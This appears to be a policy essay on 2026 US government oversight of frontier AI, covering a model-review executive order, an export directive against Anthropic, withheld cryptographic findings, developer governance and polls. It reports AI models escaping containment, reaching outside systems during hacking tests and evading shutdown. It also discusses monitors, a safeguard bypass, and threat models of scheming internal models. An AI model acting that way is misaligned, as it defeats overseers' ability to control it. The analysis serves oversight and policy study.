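The Pentagon fought Anthropic over the military's use of Claude. In June 2026 other parts of the US government began deciding which models everyone else could use, and by December officials were also helping to decide who could learn of those models' findings.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a review that developers can request before releasing a model.

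1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies run classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building reaches the threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials, and a model that qualifies becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to other "trusted partners".
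4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

Developers can decline at every step, and the order states that it creates no mandatory licence or permit. Just Security points out that the order does not give the purpose of the 30 days, though press reports suggest that officials would look for vulnerabilities to fix before public release. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not meet it.

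An earlier draft allowed 90 days for each review. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Trump cancelled that draft's signing in May, about three hours before the ceremony, after his former AI adviser David Sacks phoned him. The paper also cites a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that pace, officials would have had about six models under review at any one time with 90-day reviews, compared with two with 30-day reviews.

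Before the order, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office, had already completed more than 40 model assessments under agreements with developers, Lawfare reported. The order gave the NSA, an intelligence agency, the power to classify models. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order provided no new money and would miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short.

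### The June directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

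The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way round Fable's safeguards against hacking. It examined a demonstration and found that the technique exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. US officials had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but this early access did not prevent a sudden recall.

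Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its argument about the standard is sound. The company doubts that any developer can block every narrow bypass, and if enough people try, somebody will almost certainly find one. A government that recalled every model with a narrow bypass would therefore leave almost none on the market. A more workable test would be how much risk the bypass adds.

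Barring foreigners was also an odd remedy, because a bypass works just as well for an American criminal. Officials probably chose export controls because they were the quickest legal tool they had. The executive order, then ten days old, gave them no power to block a release.

SC Media reported that more than 100 security leaders and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the directive. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepted in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states may regulate AI companies, but wanted a "more grounded and transparent process". Security experts are well placed to judge whether a hacking technique adds anything new. But officials may have had intelligence that the signatories could not see, and some signatories presumably wanted the models for their own work.

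Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had to rely on public accounts and outside experts to work out what the Commerce Department had done. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they describe the directive as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. They believed the department had relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence, and they asked for evidence of a risk of that kind. They also asked whether officials had tested rival models by the same standard, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who could restore access.

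Anthropic had no published criteria to meet and no clear route of appeal. US export law exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of agency action. The company negotiated for about two and a half weeks before the government let it restore access. Foreign organisations waited longer for the more capable Mythos models.

### Control by request

OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 without receiving a formal order. By 26 June it was offering the model only to a small group of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). It later released the model to the public. A company can challenge an order in court, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon called it a supply-chain risk, but a request gives a judge much less to review. A developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next model also has good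 reason to agree.

The agencies finished the detailed framework for reviewing models by their 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials showed the framework to large developers but not to most open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it.

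The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the system "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No one seems to have announced its publication since. Secrecy removes one of the main advantages of licensing over informal pressure, because developers cannot plan for rules they have not read and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply them evenly.

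The White House has also sought promises from the companies. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December, the companies and the president's AI task force set deadlines, including one to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord is not legally binding, so participation in the government's review was still formally voluntary in early December 2026. But developers knew that officials had once used export controls to take a model off the market overnight.

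### For and against a government gatekeeper

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft order because they thought the government would interfere with AI whether or not it had a settled process. Without one, they expected officials to make private deals case by case, and then to overreact when a serious attack occurred. The June directive, issued 17 days after they published this argument, was as improvised as they had feared, even though no known attack had prompted it.

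Government review could also reduce the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic developer would no longer decide alone. Officials may know from intelligence work which attackers are close to using a capability. Voters can also replace the leaders who appoint those officials. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided Congress creates a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

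But a single reviewer with a veto can make the opposite mistake and withhold a useful model from everyone. A US review also binds only companies under US jurisdiction. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August without needing American approval, so attackers could download a strong hacking model whatever the NSA decided about American ones. A review that delays only the models defenders prefer could leave defenders worse off.

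On the day of the signing, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned that a voluntary review could turn into gatekeeping that protects established companies and gives future administrations leverage over developers (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein similarly accept that officials who use a classified test and help choose the trusted partners can favour some companies over others, and that those left out may be less prepared for an attack.

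Secrecy makes such favouritism hard to rule out. When the Commerce Department sent its June letter, the government was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's designation. No public evidence connects the two actions, but the government could show they were separate only by publishing its criteria.

The government would also have to protect the information it collected. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers. The NSA, which leads the classified tests, has already lost control of one of its hacking tools, EternalBlue.

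Other countries bear many of these burdens but have no vote. As written, the June directive denied access to British officials at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy links the American system to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without depending on another's permission. A foreign hospital that builds its systems on an American model now has to plan for the possibility of losing access within hours. An open-weight Chinese model may look safer to that hospital because nobody can withdraw it, even if its safeguards are weaker. Restrictions meant to keep capabilities from rivals could therefore lead foreign customers to choose those rivals' models.

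### Publishing the attack on HAWK

When a government restricts who may use a model, it does not control what the model has already discovered. In 2026 Anthropic handled two such discoveries very differently. Both were in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them.

The first concerned HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or program comes from the right sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. One researcher working with Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing.

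Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking a key. Halving a strength of 128 bits therefore cuts the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

Anthropic published the attack on HAWK on 28 July, and the designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Publication carried little risk because nobody yet relied on HAWK. It allowed other cryptographers to check the result and the standards agency NIST to avoid adopting a weak scheme. A delay would have protected nobody and might have let companies start building HAWK into their products.

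### Withholding the December findings

The second discovery came when researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

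The public learned about the findings in stages. Much of the timeline comes from *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News and based on two unnamed sources.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Not disclosed | Anthropic and OpenAI report the weaknesses to the US government |
| October | Anthropic pauses its AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request |
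| November | Google brings similar research almost to a standstill, also at the NSA's request |
| 2 December | Three US agencies announce that AI companies have found weaknesses |
| 3 December | NIST urges a faster move to post-quantum standards |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI describe their role |
| 6 December | Reuters reports the pauses and the NSA's plans for further restrictions |

OpenAI also paused such work recently. If the findings prompted the pauses, the government knew about them at least a month before the public did.

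The companies could not treat these weaknesses like HAWK because the systems affected are in use and replacing them is slow. Shevlane and Dafoe's test for publishing a flaw is how easily a solution can reach everyone at risk. Here a solution exists, but organisations have to install it in a vast number of devices and programs, which would take far longer than the usual 90 days for repairing a software flaw. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what is wrong and have skilled engineers, do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that an executive order from June gave federal agencies until 2035 to complete the move, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

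Even a warning without details can help an attacker. Rivals now know that there is something to find, as they did after the first news that an atomic bomb was possible. ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the three agencies behind the announcement, presumably accepted this risk because they needed to persuade people to start replacing the old systems. They judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

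Secrecy gives only partial protection. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. They may also collect sensitive data that people encrypt with a weak algorithm and send during the delay, and keeping the weakness secret or fixing it next year would not get that data back.

### Who holds the knowledge

A few companies and officials now know which widely used systems are weak, and everyone else has to act on their word. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, was briefed before it endorsed the government's advice, according to its chief executive. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency also received an American briefing and confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. A small software company that received no briefing has to plan the same costly move without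 knowing which of its systems are weakest.

Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, criticizes this arrangement in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). He writes that, as he understands it, independent experts who know the details have been sworn to secrecy. They may lose access to the most important development in their field if they speak. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, did not say which algorithms were weak either (NIST, 2026). Soghoian concedes that the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, has given the public the most useful technical information.

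That distrust comes from the NSA's two jobs, protecting American communications and breaking foreign ones. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, quotes Soghoian as telling Reuters that outsiders can never tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge. He asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and was exploiting them. The British agency's description of the discovery as new is some evidence against this, but that agency belongs to GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking service. Soghoian also thinks the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which US officials decide which software flaws to disclose, is biased towards secrecy.

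Vague warnings also did harm. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will replace their systems too hastily and cause failures. With more detail, organisations could have started with the systems most at risk, but attackers would also have known where to look.

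The NSA might restrict new research as well as existing findings. According to Geo News, it has proposed requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limiting what commercial users can do, and giving itself a "first look" at significant discoveries. Reuters could not establish whether these proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them. Clearances could exclude the many foreign researchers at American AI companies, some of whom might lose the right to read their own work.

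Sam Altman calls codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and thinks officials are right to decide who sees such research and when. Limiting access to a small group also reduces the risk of a leak. Anthropic and OpenAI are more cautious about the government's role in their joint statement, which cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

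How long secrecy can work depends mainly on how soon others find the weaknesses. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. Two American companies each found some of the weaknesses independently, which suggests that the ability is not rare among frontier developers. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If that gap also applies to cryptography, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the lead.

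In November, Anthropic showed another set of results to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, and then published them. The results concerned lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the withheld weaknesses. The panel judged the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use, so the public did not have to take Anthropic's or the NSA's word for it.

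Soghoian proposes something similar for the withheld findings. The government would brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and NIST would speak for the government instead of the NSA. These experts could confirm how serious the problem is without explaining how to exploit it, though each additional person briefed makes a leak more likely. Anthropic and OpenAI could also follow the example of the physicists who kept fission research secret in 1940 but recorded when each paper arrived. The companies could deposit dated accounts of their findings with an independent body, to be opened once most systems had moved to the new standards. Outsiders could then judge whether the delay had protected the public or mainly helped the NSA to spy.

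## The record of AI developers as custodians

A developer that keeps a dangerous model to itself still trusts its own staff and the barriers around its test machines. Before 2026, outsiders knew little about how well AI companies controlled their unreleased models. Since July, the companies have disclosed several failures, and an outside evaluator has reviewed one company's safety case in detail.

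### Containment failures and pauses

After two of its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using internet tools, then let the work resume job by job. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety rules. It paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage of training, on its newest models for two weeks, and also put its largest planned run on hold.

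OpenAI previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. In its new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the work, so a model could misbehave for about an hour. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers.

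These measures did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI described them, a research model got limited internet access through a gap in the filtering around its training environment. Its shutdown mechanism failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training has no live internet connection. The rules also provide for a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, not counting the time a person or monitor takes to notice the problem.

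OpenAI lost time in both pauses while its competitors kept working, which counts in its favour. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. But OpenAI alone decided when each pause should end. By 11 September, 35 days after judging that Astra might be Critical, it had launched the model and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was so short of computing power, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

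Anthropic's models also got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, all during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it a real connection. Anthropic found three of the cases in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January, and found it in August only while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator.

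### What a disclosed incident can prove

A disclosed incident proves that a failure happened, but the number of disclosures is a poor measure of how safe a company is. Suppose one developer has five incidents, detects 80 per cent of them and publishes everything it detects. Another has fifty, detects 10 per cent and publishes a fifth of those. The first will report four incidents and the second one, although the second had ten times as many. If customers and legislators punish whoever reports most, developers will have a reason to stop looking for incidents.

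After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A search with a 50 per cent chance of catching each incident would catch all four only about 6 per cent of the time, so this one probably catches more than half. But a search that misses a quarter of incidents would still catch all four about 32 per cent of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incident.

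A company's factual reports of its own failures deserve more weight than its explanations of them. Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later withdrew the claim. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, included the episode in a list of complaints, and Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reprints both the list and Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

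Companies sometimes volunteer facts that embarrass them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that document, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also disclosed a case in which unrestricted AI agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. These admissions are evidence of candour, but they also show that the company was less competent than it had believed.

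### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The outside evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and assesses the risks they pose. In October it reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. The argument has four main steps:

1. The models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly.
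2. The misbehaviour that Anthropic already knows about would do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is very unlikely.
4. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would have some chance of stopping it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk from misalignment was probably low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than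 the public evidence suggested.

METR's agreement therefore depends mostly on the first step, which will hold less well as Anthropic builds more capable models. Reassurance will then have to come from the safeguards, which METR trusted less.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but did neither. In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated AI research was low, and Anthropic agreed to revise the text. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in mid-October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks and almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic had no veto over their risk analysis.

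For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators had closer access. They again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could still redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. As a result, readers cannot check most of the reasons for METR's conclusion.

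Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings is some evidence of independence, but it does not address Anthropic's power to revoke that authority.

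### Dismissals and warnings at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no further detail.

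Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored. The three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter, they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

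Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a confidentiality rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in other staff. Outsiders cannot tell without the investigation's evidence. Either way, any employee asked to brief an evaluator now has reason to worry about saying too much.

The dismissals followed a month of public alarm. Siddiqui reported that in September, former researchers' warnings spread widely online and some employees resigned. Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. People who have worked on unreleased models know things that outsiders don't, so their warnings deserve attention. But those who resign are the most worried, and confidentiality agreements may keep them from publishing their evidence.

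### Capabilities used only inside a company

The most capable AI model may be one the public has never used. On 15 July, Anthropic's strongest model was unreleased, and the company considered it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it.

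Stix and colleagues think companies will increasingly keep their best systems for internal use. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do their work may be worth more as a researcher than as a product. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's own figure that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI development tasks.

Stix and colleagues describe two dangers. A model that secretly pursues its own goals could help build its successors, gaining resources and influence without anyone noticing. Or a company could use an obedient model to gain enormous power unnoticed, as in an AI-enabled coup. A model used inside a company may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version the company sells.

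Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy increases the risks of losing control of AI and of concentrating power. Only a small group of insiders, under pressure to win, would judge whether the system was safe, and the many scientists outside the project could not correct their mistakes. People affected by the project could not object because they would not know about it.

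The counterargument is that disclosure can guide rivals and wider access makes theft more likely. Releasing a dangerous model merely to avoid secrecy could do more harm than withholding it, as Anthropic judged with Mythos Preview.

This is a strong reason to keep weights and training methods secret, but a weaker reason to hide that a model exists, how dangerous it is or whether it has escaped. Stix and colleagues propose giving that information to selected officials and cleared staff. They also propose rules on who may use an internal model, a board to oversee those decisions, tests for scheming before internal use, and emergency plans made jointly with governments.

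### Company charters and owners

Companies have also adopted structures meant to restrain their executives. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public-benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so a hospital harmed by a model could not use this rule.

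Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees elect some of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed the trust so that they would eventually elect a majority. Directors can replace a chief executive, so the trust has real power. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic has now filed to sell shares to the public.

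The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's operating company, and its safety committee can halt a model's release. On paper, this is a stronger power than any the outside evaluators have. But when the structure took effect in 2025, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company board they were meant to oversee.

An earlier OpenAI board tried to use its formal power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Most of the staff, who stood to lose a great deal if the board prevailed, threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board.

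### Safety frameworks and safety cases

A safety framework sets out which capabilities a developer considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promised in its framework to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI decides whether a model is Critical and writes the standard for safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards to the company's leaders, who may reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

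Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed costly choices Anthropic had made for safety, including strict biological filters, the delay of Mythos and the clash with the Pentagon. These choices are evidence of goodwill, but outsiders get little extra protection from a promise that the company can withdraw when keeping it becomes expensive.

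A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It demands more than a list of thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September that developers document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November the company required a review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before release.

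### Auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more documents is not enough, because many important details should stay confidential and need experts to interpret them. They propose that auditors see those details and publish a conclusion. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, internal models and how it makes decisions, because a test of one model could miss a danger elsewhere.

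Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2, which they recommend as the next goal for leading developers, requires more access and less reliance on the company's word. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Audits can therefore catch honest mistakes more reliably than deliberate deception. In Olken's Indonesian experiment, more than two-thirds of the theft remained even when an audit was certain.

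An auditor that depends on a developer's fees may also hesitate to criticise that developer. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, limits on moving between auditing and industry jobs, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### The White House accord and the state laws

The companies' September pledge is formally called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a name that refers broadly to AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers board oversight, audits and internal controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message as "police yourselves". The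 December deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice but carry no legal penalty.

State laws do carry penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

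A $1 million penalty is less than 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company that New York's law covers. The European Union's AI Act, which also requires a safety framework, allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

A law that makes developers keep their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Calvin objected that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance that included no binding commitments on internal deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian and European rules, covers internal use only for risks from models that evade oversight, and only in some cases.

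California also protects whistleblowers who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Those recipients do not include private evaluators such as METR, so the law might not protect an employee in Korbak's position, regardless of the facts of his case.

| Mechanism | What it can compel | Could an unwilling developer ignore it? |
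|---|---|---|
| Public-benefit status | Directors must consider the public | Largely, unless major shareholders sue |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | A change of directors at Anthropic | No, but enough shareholders could change the trust |
| OpenAI Foundation | A change of directors, or a halt to a release | No, but the foundation's directors must be willing to act |
| Framework or safety case | Nothing, unless a law enforces it | Yes, by rewriting it |
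| Invited evaluators | Nothing, though they can publish criticism | Yes, by ending their access |
| White House accord | Nothing | Yes, at a political cost |
| State laws | Published frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | Not lawfully, but it could afford the fines |

The state laws are the hardest of these for a developer to escape, but they mainly require it to disclose information, not to stop. A developer could meet every deadline and still train a dangerous model and use it internally. The June export-control directive against Anthropic, though improvised, came closest to an outside order to stop.

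## Surveys of whom the public trusts

Companies and officials wrote most of the rules on who may use powerful AI, often in private, and the people a mistake would hurt had little say. Pollsters have asked some of those people whom they would trust. Public trust can be misplaced, but in a democracy whoever controls powerful AI needs the public's consent as well as competence.

### Polls on the Pentagon dispute

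On 25 February 2026, two days before Hegseth's deadline in the dispute over Claude, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 US adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 67 per cent thought technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees. Support fell to 53 per cent when the question presented giving the military full access as the alternative.

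More polls followed in March, after the government acted against Anthropic. YouGov (2026) polled Americans for *The Economist* from 6 to 9 March. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) covers 1,541 registered voters surveyed online from 8 to 12 March. TEAM LEWIS, a marketing agency, surveyed 1,000 people that month, and Robbins (2026) published the results in April.

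| Poll | Question, in short | Company's side | Government's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | May AI companies ban uses such as domestic surveillance, or must they give the military full access? | 53% | 29% |
| YouGov | May AI companies restrict military use, or may the military use the tools as it wants? | 44% | 25% |
| Change Research | What if a company objects to some military uses? | 42% | 17% (23% want a compromise) |
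| Change Research | Anthropic or Hegseth? | 47% | 31% |
| TEAM LEWIS | Should companies have a say in military use, or government alone? | 61% | 24% |
| ITIF | Is penalising Anthropic overreach, or necessary for national security? | 47% | 29% |
| TEAM LEWIS | Do you approve of calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | 24% | 48% |

Anthropic's side leads in every row except the last. The TEAM LEWIS results look especially odd, because 48 per cent approved of the label and 61 per cent wanted companies to have a say. Those shares total 109 per cent, so at least 9 per cent of the sample held both views.

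The two views are compatible. The 61 per cent includes people who wanted companies to have only a "limited" say, and they may think the government should have the last word. "Supply-chain risk" also sounds like a routine security precaution, whereas ITIF's question included the phrase "government overreach". Few people knew enough to answer without being influenced by the wording. In ITIF's poll, 56 per cent had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and 30 per cent had no opinion on supply-chain-risk designations.

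### How wording, timing and sponsors change the answers

Naming a politician seems to divide people further. YouGov's question named nobody, and Republicans favoured the military over companies by 47 per cent to 24, while Democrats favoured companies by 64 to 10. Change Research described the positions of Anthropic and Hegseth, and Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62 per cent to 14, while Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78 to 4. Registered voters may be more partisan than other adults, which could explain part of the difference.

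Timing may also matter. In ITIF's February poll, 43 per cent of Republicans would have let companies restrict military uses, compared with 24 per cent in YouGov's poll two weeks later. Between the two polls, Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, which gave Republicans a president's decision to defend. But ITIF's question also mentioned surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the effects of timing and wording can't be separated.

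A Data for Progress poll isolates the effect of wording better, because the same 1,251 likely voters answered both versions of the question between 6 and 8 March. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports that 53 per cent opposed letting the government compel unrestricted access to AI for military operations, and 66 per cent opposed it when the purpose was to analyse citizens' personal data.

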